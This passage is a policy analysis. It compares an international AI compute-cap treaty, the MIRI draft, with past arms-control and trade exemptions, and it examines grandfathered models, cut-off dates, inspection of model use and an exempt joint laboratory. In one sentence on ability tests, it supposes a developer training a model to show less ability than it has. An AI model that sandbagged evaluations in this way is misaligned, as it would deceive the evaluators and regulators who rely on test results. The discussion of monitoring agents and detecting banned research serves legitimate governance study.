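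A state must give the convention's secretariat the location, equipment list and detailed diagrams of a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. Planned changes need the same notice. Each year the state reports what the facility made, used and stored, and separately forecasts the next year's production. Inspectors visit the site and may leave monitoring instruments there. The state may transfer the chemicals only to another member state, usually after 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

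That notice period caused problems for diagnostic laboratories, which need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1. Member states later added a paragraph that lets them report medical transfers of up to 5 milligrams at the time of transfer. They could make this exception safely because they could specify the exact amount it covered.

The exemption also extends to chemicals added to the list later. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, explained in a notice (OPCW, 2020) that the existing declaration rules for Schedule 1 facilities would apply to the additions, so states did not have to negotiate a new exemption.

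The convention required states to destroy their existing weapons within ten years of its entry into force in 1997, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after the final deadline, but inspectors watched the work and the declared stocks are gone. States have not cheated mainly through the small facilities the convention permits. International investigators found that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria had joined and declared its weapons. Syria's government had evidently hidden some sarin or made more in secret, and a tight exemption does not prevent either.

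### Smallpox and the deadline that keeps moving

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people it infected. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, laboratories still had samples of variola, the virus that causes it. WHO asked countries to destroy the samples or send them to one of two approved laboratories, in the United States and Russia. The Deccan Herald's *Why we still need smallpox* explains that public health officials have assumed everyone complied in good faith.

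These rules come from resolutions of the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, not from a treaty. Under the bargain, the two laboratories would hold the virus temporarily, for research that would help if smallpox returned, and then destroy it.

The smallpox virus stocks were first due to be destroyed in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the United States and other developed countries pressed for a delay. In 1996, according to WHO, the World Health Assembly moved the date to June 1999. It then postponed destruction to 2002 at the latest, and that year its resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) let the laboratories keep the virus for longer. In 2005 the Assembly again decided against immediate destruction, and members considered letting scientists genetically manipulate fragments of the virus, according to Tanne's *World Health Assembly votes not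 to destroy smallpox virus* (2005). After more postponements, the Assembly endorsed continued retention in 2024. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page lists the next review for 2029, "or sooner as needed".

The advisory committee supports keeping the live smallpox virus because research with it could improve preparation for smallpox and the treatment of mpox, a related disease. Critics reply that the useful work is largely done. The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* reports an argument that scientists have sequenced many strains and can make the important proteins without the live virus. A major review in 2011 concluded that the research programme was nearly finished, but campaign groups later complained in the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the amount of approved research was growing.

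There will probably always be new research questions to justify another delay. The deadline is also weak because the two governments that hold the virus wanted to keep it and help decide whether to extend the deadline. The Assembly has no means of taking the virus from them.

The other controls have worked better. WHO's committee must oversee all research with the live virus, and inspectors check safety and security at both sites every two years, according to a WHO report to the 2019 Assembly. No outbreak is known to have started at either laboratory since WHO limited the virus to these sites. Relying on everyone else's good faith has worked less well. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of variola from the 1950s, some of them still viable.

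### The nuclear cut-off date

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other country could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date was already 18 months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. Qualifying also depended on having exploded a device, which other countries could detect, rather than on possessing one, which they might have argued about for years. India, which first tested a device in 1974 and has never joined, could not enter as a nuclear-weapon state unless the members amended the treaty.

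Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that every party would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no warhead limits and no deadline. The treaty requires international inspections only for the states that gave up nuclear weapons, so the five allowed to keep them face lighter checks.

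The five nuclear-weapon states say they are honouring Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and American officials in particular have stressed that the article requires negotiations, not a result. Other members point out that more than half a century has passed and that all five states are modernising their weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice unanimously found a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as to pursue them. When the Marshall Islands later sued Britain, India and Pakistan, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether those countries had met any such duty.

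States without nuclear weapons also lost some leverage in 1995, when the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the members had to decide whether to continue it. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The treaty has done better at preventing new arsenals. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. So the exception for the five has not destroyed the general rule, though North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. But the exception shows no sign of ending, because the treaty set no deadline for it.

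### Battleships by name

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, dealt with existing weapons in much more detail. The five countries agreed to stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for about ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, lists 70 capital ships by name and tonnage. The United States could keep 18, Britain 22, and the other three 10 each. The Americans, British and Japanese had to dispose of every other capital ship they had built or were building.

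No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons. One ship on the list, the 41,200-ton British *Hood*, exceeded this limit, and Britain kept it. An AI treaty would follow the same pattern if it set a compute cap and listed the larger models that companies could keep using. However, *Hood* was only 18% over the limit, while some existing models are at several hundred times the MIRI draft's cap.

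The treaty also restricted improvements to the ships on the list. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, about 9% of a large battleship's displacement. They could not change the side armour or main guns, with narrow exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. These rules let navies protect existing ships against new threats without building what amounted to new battleships. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training is meant to make a similar distinction.

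#### The price of one ship

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing to scrap everything under construction and fix American, British and Japanese strength at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Nakatani, 2021) explains that the Japanese navy believed it needed 70% of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy's estimate was about the same.

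The two sides also disagreed about whether to count unfinished ships. In the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes said the experts had broadly agreed on the figures but not on this question. He insisted on counting the ships because the United States had already paid for so much construction. Developers with half-finished training runs could make the same argument.

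The hardest case was the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that Hughes had put on the scrap list. The Japanese delegation refused to give it up. According to a press report of the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, pleaded to keep the ship, citing how strongly people in Japan felt about it.

Keeping the *Mutsu* gave Japan two battleships of the latest design, so the other powers demanded compensation. According to an official statement in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, the United States would finish two ships that were about 90% complete and scrap two older ones. Britain had nothing comparable under construction. After several days of bargaining, it won the right to build two new battleships and agreed to scrap four old ones. The dispute over the *Mutsu* added five battleships to Hughes's original proposal,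 according to Navy General Board, a naval history site.

Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain had formally ordered four huge ships a few weeks before the conference solely to have something to trade. The Treasury never intended to pay for them, but they still counted towards the tonnage that Britain gave up.

#### Hulls that became aircraft carriers

Article IX allowed each country to convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, 6,000 more than the normal limit. The stated reason was economy, since the countries had already spent heavily on the hulls. The Americans converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the Japanese the *Akagi* and *Kaga* (Naval Gazing, 2018). The two Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when carriers were becoming more important than the battleships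 that the negotiators had carefully counted.

The main bargain lasted about 14 years. The powers scrapped their ships, with most vessels on the first list due to be unusable within six months and destroyed within 18. Competition moved partly to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each one but not the total. Japan had accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a freeze on fortifying certain Pacific islands, but opponents in its navy challenged the limits from 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934, and its delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. According to the US Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed because they expected to win a new race. The treaty expired in December 1936, ending the limits on both new and old ships.

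### Old laws under a new trade agreement

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 grandfathered existing laws that conflicted with Part II, which contains most of its rules on how governments may treat foreign goods. Many countries had such laws, and parliaments could have delayed the agreement for years if ratification had depended on changing them all first. The founding governments instead signed a protocol, later published by the World Trade Organization (WTO), in which they promised to apply Part II from 1 January 1948 "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation".

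They expected this to last only a short time, until a planned International Trade Organization took over, but the US Congress never approved that organization. The exception had no end date, so it continued. Decades later, a WTO edition of the agreement still described every member as applying it "provisionally".

Panels of trade experts narrowed the exception by ruling that it protected an old law only if the law required officials to break the rules, and that a government could not amend the law to make it conflict more with the agreement. The United States had long banned imports of many books by American authors unless they were printed in the United States or Canada. Congress had set the ban to end in 1982 but then extended it, and in 1984 a panel ruled that the exception did not cover the extension.

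The general exception ended in 1995 after 47 years, when GATT became part of the new World Trade Organization. SUNS's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* leaves out the old protocol and its clause on existing legislation.

The Jones Act of 1920, which bars foreign-built ships from carrying goods between American ports, kept its protection under a special exemption that the United States obtained for laws of this kind. The United States described the exemption in the WTO's *Five-Year Review of the Exemption Provided Under Paragraph 3 of the GATT* (1999). WTO members must review the exemption regularly, but it doesn't lapse if they fail to agree. In December 2025, Third World Network reported that members were still discussing it.

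### What kept the exceptions narrow

| Case | Ceiling | What the exception names | Inspection | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | None on American bombs | One Authority | By the Authority | When controls worked |
| Chemical weapons | One tonne per state | Listed chemicals, one main facility | Yes | None |
| Smallpox | None | Two laboratories | Every two years | Repeatedly postponed |
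| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | States that tested before 1967 | Not compulsory for the five | None |
| Washington Treaty | Tonnage, guns and refits | 70 ships | None | 1936, for the whole treaty |
| GATT | None | Laws older than the agreement | None | None until 1995 |

Numerical ceilings have the best record. The chemical exemption has no end date, but it has stayed small because no state may exceed one tonne. A ceiling also makes inspection useful because inspectors can compare what they find with a set figure. The exemptions in the MIRI draft have no numerical ceiling.

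Naming the permitted items prevents a different kind of growth. Nobody could build a battleship in 1925 and claim it was old, because its name would not have been on the list. But a list encourages negotiators to bargain over each entry, as they did over the *Mutsu*, so they may do better to agree on a general test before they discuss particular models.

End dates have most often failed to work as intended. The smallpox deadlines were postponed because the holders wanted more time, and the GATT exception survived because its end depended on an organisation that never opened. A firmer rule would end the permission automatically unless a large majority voted to renew it, and the holders could not block the result. The end date should apply only to the exception, so that the general limits stay in force after it ends. In 1936 the limits on everyone expired together.

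### Where the comparison with AI fails

Each battleship on the 1922 list was a single ship, but a model on a similar list could be running in thousands of places, so listing it would not limit how much people used it. The treaty would also need a ceiling on copies or on the chips that run them, and neither would be easy to enforce once the weights were public. Scrapping a model would also be harder to verify, because a company cannot yet prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, whereas anyone could see that a battleship had lost its guns.

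Smallpox stocks are the closest match to model weights, because a laboratory can grow more virus from one vial. The smallpox genome is public, and in 2018 Canadian scientists published their reconstruction of the related horsepox virus from purchased DNA. But model weights are easier to copy, since that takes a disk and a few hours rather than the skill and specialised laboratory needed to grow a dangerous virus.

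The second difference is that a permitted AI model, unlike a stock of sarin or a battleship, can help develop a more capable successor. It can write software, generate training examples and help researchers look for more efficient methods. A company could use a grandfathered model this way without changing its weights, and the resulting method might allow a more capable model to be trained below the cap. The converted aircraft carriers are a partial precedent, but each conversion took years in a shipyard where foreign observers could watch it.

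A fixed annual ceiling is also weaker for an exempt AI laboratory than for a chemical facility. If a chemical facility makes its permitted amount every year, the tenth year's output is no more dangerous than the first year's. A laboratory that trains one model a year at a fixed number of FLOP could use each model to improve the next. This is a further reason to lower the laboratory's ceiling over time, or to apply it to measured abilities as well as computation.

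## Does leaving existing models in use undermine the limits?

A compute cap stops developers from training larger models, but they can keep using the models they already have. If they use them for AI research, they could find better methods that gradually undermine the cap, even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues knew this when they chose to let people keep running existing models, and their choice depends on an assumption about what those models can do.

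### The assumption behind the MIRI draft's tolerance

A treaty that switched off existing chatbots and coding assistants would be costly and unpopular, and nobody could recall the open-weight models. Scher and colleagues also want to offer states access to AI as a reason to join the treaty. The drafters describe their leniency as an attempt to balance costs and benefits, and admit they may not have found the best balance.

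In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to bring superintelligence much closer. This was a cautious opinion, not a test result. They would want the treaty to control inference as well, by more invasive means, if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through its use alone or automate much of AI development. Scher also said in the 2025 talk that a ban on training is enough only while nobody has trained a dangerous model.

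The draft's articles contain no such condition and let people run every model that exists when the treaty enters into force, whatever it can do. The drafters were judging the models that existed in August 2025, but a treaty that took effect in 2028 would also allow any model built in the meantime.

AI research matters so much here because a model's abilities depend on how efficiently developers use computation, as well as how much they use. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the cap were below the amount of computation used today. Based on past trends, Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would, in three years, match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research, it would match 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 700 times the cap. These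 figures are a worst case because they assume that the treaty's ban on such research fails completely. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

### Can existing models advance AI research?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of this in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the AI's part in them on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from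 a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 it works without people.

By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone. These figures are self-reported, with Claude rating Claude's contribution. They also don't measure how important each task was, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without having any of the few ideas that matter most.

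Outside evidence followed in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People still controlled the research, but METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

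That last finding weakens the case for a compute cap, because a cap restricts an input that doesn't explain the acceleration. But it doesn't show that a cap would fail, because Anthropic's training runs were presumably still growing, and METR could not observe what would happen if that growth stopped.

The study was less independent than a treaty inspection would be. Anthropic invited METR, and the scores come from the company's own version of an Epoch AI index. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of the conclusions but accepted that heavy redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two estimates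 are compatible because Anthropic judged the pace of its work, while METR measured the growth of scores and used later data.

Individual researchers claim much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, people who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such estimates are unreliable, but they also exceed the overall speedup because making one step in a process faster doesn't shorten the others, an effect known as Amdahl's law. If AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the slow step at Anthropic by mid-2026.

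AI does less well without people. According to McCandlish's reply in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR thought progress could accelerate further. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The same article reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that could do AI research by March 2028, so it doesn't claim to have one yet.

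The best models of late 2026 don't replace AI researchers, but they seem to make them considerably faster. The drafters assumed that using existing models would not *substantially advance* the creation of superintelligence, but a model can do that even when people direct it. For the best models, the assumption had probably stopped being true by the autumn of 2026. It still looks reasonable for the models available to Scher and colleagues. If Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's work in February 2026, the models of the previous August probably led almost none, although people might get more out of them with today's tools.

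A treaty would also make this kind of research harder than it is at Anthropic. Researchers test ideas about training by training models, and the MIRI draft would require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. They could still run many small experiments. A declared cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in under three hours, or about 3,000 such runs in a year. Whether that is enough depends on how often methods that work on small models also work on large ones, and none of the 2026 studies tested a laboratory under such limits.

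#### Danger from use alone

Some models may be dangerous even if nobody uses them for research. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before anyone attacks it, but OpenAI still restricted access. Apart from its general bans on building superintelligence and on certain research, the MIRI draft has no rule on who may use an old model or for what, so grandfathering such models would mean relying on their owners to keep the restrictions.

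### How a frozen model can yield more

People can get better work from a model without changing its weights. They can write clearer prompts, let it run code and read the error messages, or split a project among several copies that check one another.

They can also spend more computation on each problem. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem only 1% of the time, but a program can recognise a correct answer. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This works well when a computer can check the answer, for example by testing whether a change makes a program run faster, but it helps much less when an expert has to judge each answer.

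A third method, called distillation, has a developer train a smaller model on the old model's solutions to a large number of problems. The smaller model usually has less knowledge, but it can learn to do particular tasks nearly as well and costs much less to run. A new model trained within the cap could therefore acquire some of the abilities of one trained with hundreds of times as much computation. Distillation could also spread the abilities of a private model, because a customer who can collect enough of its answers doesn't need its weights.

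The MIRI draft deals with distillation best. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes generating data. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could check the training data and reject techniques not on the approved list. The technical body could also test the new model afterwards. Below that threshold, a developer could distil an old model without permission, and a run of that size may be enough to teach a narrow skill.

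The draft treaty does not clearly restrict better prompting. Its article on research bans improvements to methods for *training* general-purpose models, and its definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes prompting. But Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. A company that found a much better way to organise a hundred copies of an old model could fairly argue that the text permits it. The Director-General could use the 30-day emergency power to close this gap, but only temporarily.

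The draft's model reviews don't fill this gap either. They apply to models that developers created through declared training or post-training, so the technical body has no stated power to test an old model that nobody has retrained. The commentary does say the body has reason to follow new prompting methods. It would make sense to let the body retest the strongest old models every year with the best tools then available.

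The draft doesn't limit how much inference anyone may run. Its closest provision is a power to limit the yearly production of AI chips, which is meant to stop states from preparing to break out of the treaty. Together with the ban on designing better chips, such limits would slow growth in the total supply of inference. The supply would probably jump at first, though, because the companies could run old models on the chips they had used for large training runs.

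### Could inspectors see what a model is working on?

The research ban applies whether a person or a model does the research, so using an old model to invent a better training method would already be illegal, but it would be difficult to catch. The draft relies mostly on monitoring people to detect banned research. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in certain organisations. Monitoring people is plausible partly because there are so few specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher added the caveat that this approach works as long as humans, not AIs, do most of the research. If a handful of people with many copies of a model could do the work of a large team, there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might report a violation.

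Inspectors would then have to look at what the models are doing. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives an idea of the scale. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 one Anthropic system covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

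An international inspector would have a harder job than Anthropic's own staff. Code that makes a program run faster looks much the same whether the program trains a forbidden model or sorts hospital records, and a user can split a research project into innocent-looking questions. Inspectors might also need to read confidential conversations, which customers and governments would resist.

Restrictions on the largest private models still seem feasible. A treaty could require their owners to identify customers, refuse requests for help with banned research, and let outside testers check the refusals with disguised requests. It could also limit how many copies each customer may run. These rules would miss some violations, but they would make a large automated research project difficult to hide. They would do nothing about a strong open-weight model running on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s,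 so the treaty's effectiveness would depend heavily on which open models exist when it takes effect.

### Which date should decide?

Every definition of an "existing" model needs a cut-off date. If states announce the date well in advance, developers have time to train bigger models before it. A late date also allows stronger models, even if developers don't rush to beat it.

| Cut-off | Reward for rushing | What it would grandfather | Main difficulty |
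|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force (the MIRI draft) | High | Every model finished by then | Ratification could take years |
| Signature | Moderate | Models finished by the signing | The treaty might never enter into force |
| A fixed date in the past | None | Older models only | Newer services would need other treatment |
| A test of abilities | Low for dangerous models | Weaker models of any age | Tests make mistakes |

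Developers could gain a lot by rushing to train models before a treaty takes effect. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in less than three hours. The same cluster could complete a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the 60 days that Miotti's treaty leaves before it takes effect. A year would allow about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 times the cap. The owner could then run the model for as long as the treaty lasted.

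The leading companies already train large models about as fast as they can, so a deadline might not increase the total computation by much, but it would change how they used that computation. A company could stop its smaller experiments, put all its chips into one final run and leave the safety tests until afterwards.

Developers would have plenty of notice under the MIRI draft, because its staged plan begins with several rounds of transparency measures and negotiation. In one early stage, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would see a rush coming, but neither would yet have promised to stop one. Governments might use the time too. Scher warned that a state expecting inspectors in a year might first build a secret data centre.

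Using the date of signature as the cutoff for existing models would remove the reward for finishing training runs while parliaments debated ratification. Once in force, the treaty would treat a model finished after signature as a new model that had broken the cap. Investors might then hesitate to fund a model that could soon become illegal. But some treaties never enter into force. A company that expected this one to fail would carry on training, and its government might come under pressure to keep the treaty from taking effect.

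A fixed date in the past works best against a rush to train models before the cutoff, because nobody can go back and train one. States could choose the day before they announced negotiations, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty counted only nuclear tests from before 1967. They could also choose August 2025, when the drafters made their judgement about inference. That date would exclude the models behind the worrying results of 2026, but also nearly every leading product now in use, which would eliminate much of the political case for tolerating existing models. No cutoff date would remove the open-weight models released since then.

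A past cutoff date also makes it harder to prove when a model was trained. Developers can register a fingerprint of their weights before a future deadline but not before one that has already passed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest models. Release dates are much easier to establish, and basing the exemption on them would also exclude unreleased models. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 without releasing them. The MIRI draft would grandfather all three, so negotiators who considered only released models would underestimate what they were allowing.

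The last option, a test of abilities, follows the drafters' assumption most closely. A model could stay in unrestricted use if evaluators found that it gave little help with AI research or serious cyberattacks, even with the best available tools. Developers would gain nothing by rushing to train a model that would fail. But a developer might train a model to show less ability on the test than it has, and a model that passed this year might fail next year if somebody found a better way to use it. An open-weight model would remain in use even if it failed.

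A better rule would combine a past date with a test. Models released before the date could run freely unless later tests showed a serious danger. Newer private models could keep serving customers under the restrictions on research and copies described above, so the public would not lose its current services. Negotiators would still have to agree on who ran the tests, but mistakes would do less harm because a model that failed would be supervised rather than shut down.

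### Who gains from the frozen ranking?

The choice of date would also decide which companies held the best models for the life of the treaty. The leading companies' scores are close on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with 1,449 and 1,424. Under the chess-style formula behind such scores, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek corresponds to 61%.

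The top-ranked model also changes often. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index. A company expecting to release a new model in March would want the cut-off in April, while its rivals would want it in February. Governments would argue on behalf of their companies, as they did over the battleship *Mutsu*.

The gap between the leaders and everyone else matters more than the gap among the leaders. A new company could train a model with no more than 10^24 FLOP, while established companies kept selling models trained with hundreds of times as much. The established companies might well oppose a freeze, because they would lose the growth their investors expect. But once in force, it would protect them from new rivals for as long as better methods or open models didn't close the gap.

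Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. American companies would keep their models, but they would lose the chance to extend their lead, which is much of its value. China would accept having weaker private models than the United States, at least for a time, in return for an equal veto and an assurance that the gap would not widen. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR's study suggests, that assurance is worth more than it was in 2025.

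Other countries would have no vote on the council, and their companies could never legally train a model to match the ones that American and Chinese companies already had. Scher compares this arrangement to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but acknowledges in the same talk that the comparison has a weakness. A country can run a nuclear power station without having a bomb, but more powerful AI tends to be more useful and more dangerous, so a treaty that withholds the dangerous models also withholds the most useful ones.

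Many governments would give up little in practice. Companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so a state without a leading AI company is unlikely to match the most advanced models with or without a treaty. Such a state would probably care more about the price and reliability of its access to other countries' models. It might accept a freeze that guaranteed reliable, affordable access, particularly if it could also run strong open-weight models on its own chips.

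A state with a company only a year or two behind the leaders would be much harder to persuade. It would be giving up a realistic chance of catching up in order to protect companies that happened to be ahead. Guaranteed access would not make up for that, but an expiry date might. The leaders' strongest private models would lose their special permission on that date unless a large majority of members voted to renew it. The American and Chinese governments would have little reason to offer such a date, and either could veto it under the MIRI draft.

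## Does a joint laboratory concentrate too much capability?

An exempt laboratory could build models that nobody else may lawfully match. If a treaty limited every other developer to 10^24 FLOP and let the laboratory use 10^26, the laboratory could train with a hundred times as much computation. The others could catch up only by finding more efficient training methods, so the rate at which methods have improved in the past gives a rough idea of how many years ahead the laboratory would be.

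### The size of the lead

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, developers need t years to make up an R-fold disadvantage, where g^t = R, so t = log R ÷ log g. A hundredfold disadvantage takes about 4.2 years to make up if efficiency improves threefold each year, and about 2.6 years if it improves sixfold.

The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues also use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset covers more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict text such as Wikipedia articles. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months.

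Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold rate with a different method. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then used families of Meta's Llama models, which share a training method but differ in size, to estimate how much extra computation raises ability. By their estimate, a hundredfold increase in computation adds about 0.77 points. Better methods alone have added about 0.3 points a year, so developers under the cap would need about 2.6 years to gain as much.

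Such a lead would be unusual. On the same scale, GPT-5 scores 0.56 points above GPT-4.5, and the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another. The laboratory's extra computation would give it a lead nearly four times the spread among those ten models.

| Laboratory's computation relative to the cap | Lead at 3× a year | Lead at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
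| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 250 times (TAISC's upper limit) | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These figures are rough, mainly because the yearly rate is uncertain. The 95% interval in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper runs from about 5 to 14 months per halving, so a hundredfold lead would last between 2.8 and 7.8 years. The 2025 estimates range from no improvement, in which case the others would never catch up, to 50-fold a year, in which case they would catch up in 14 months. The 2024 paper also leaves out post-training, which developers could use to improve a small model further.

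New methods may also help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about one eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They estimate by extrapolation that two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88%, in logarithmic terms, of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023. Developers held at 10^24 FLOP might therefore improve more slowly than the historical trend suggests, and the laboratory's lead would last longer. This evidence is indirect because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights.

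AI could also change the rate of improvement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI may automate research on algorithms relatively early, and the exempt laboratory would have the best model for doing so. If it kept its discoveries secret and improved sixfold each year while everyone else improved threefold, its advantage would double every year, so a 100-fold advantage would become 800-fold after three years.

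Even if the laboratory published every method, it would still be ahead after 4.2 years. Outsiders would by then match its first model, but the laboratory would have used the same methods to train a better one. A treaty that copied the MIRI draft's ban on research would make the gap even harder to close, because outsiders could not legally look for the methods they needed to catch up.

### The case for one laboratory

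The usual argument for a joint project is that its members would not have to race. Scher and colleagues cite MAGIC and a 2024 proposal by Miles Brundage as plans of this kind. The research group Forethought tentatively favours an international project led by democracies in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A project without close competitors could slow down at a dangerous stage, and Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.

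Under a treaty, though, the cap does more to prevent racing than a joint laboratory does. If nobody else may train above 10^24 FLOP and inspectors can enforce the rule, the race in large training runs ends even without a joint laboratory. The exemption reduces racing only indirectly, by giving states that want more advanced AI a lawful way to get it.

A joint laboratory would also let its members pool people and money. Safety researchers from different countries could study the same model and see one another's failed experiments, which companies often have commercial reasons to hide. Forethought expects members to value sharing the costs, because on current trends the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The cost argument doesn't apply to a laboratory limited to 10^26 FLOP, since single companies have already paid for larger runs.

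Sharing the benefits could also reduce the temptation to cheat. Under Forethought's plan, countries outside the project that refrain from large training runs would receive cheap access to some of its models, a share of its equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would give a government with modest ambitions good reason to comply, but they would do less to persuade one that wanted control over the most capable model, because a customer can lose access at any time.

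### Who could take control?

One state can control a laboratory that legally belongs to many. The host government controls the roads, electricity supply and police around the site, and could arrest staff or order them to cooperate. A member with enough votes to appoint the director and choose the contractors may not need force.

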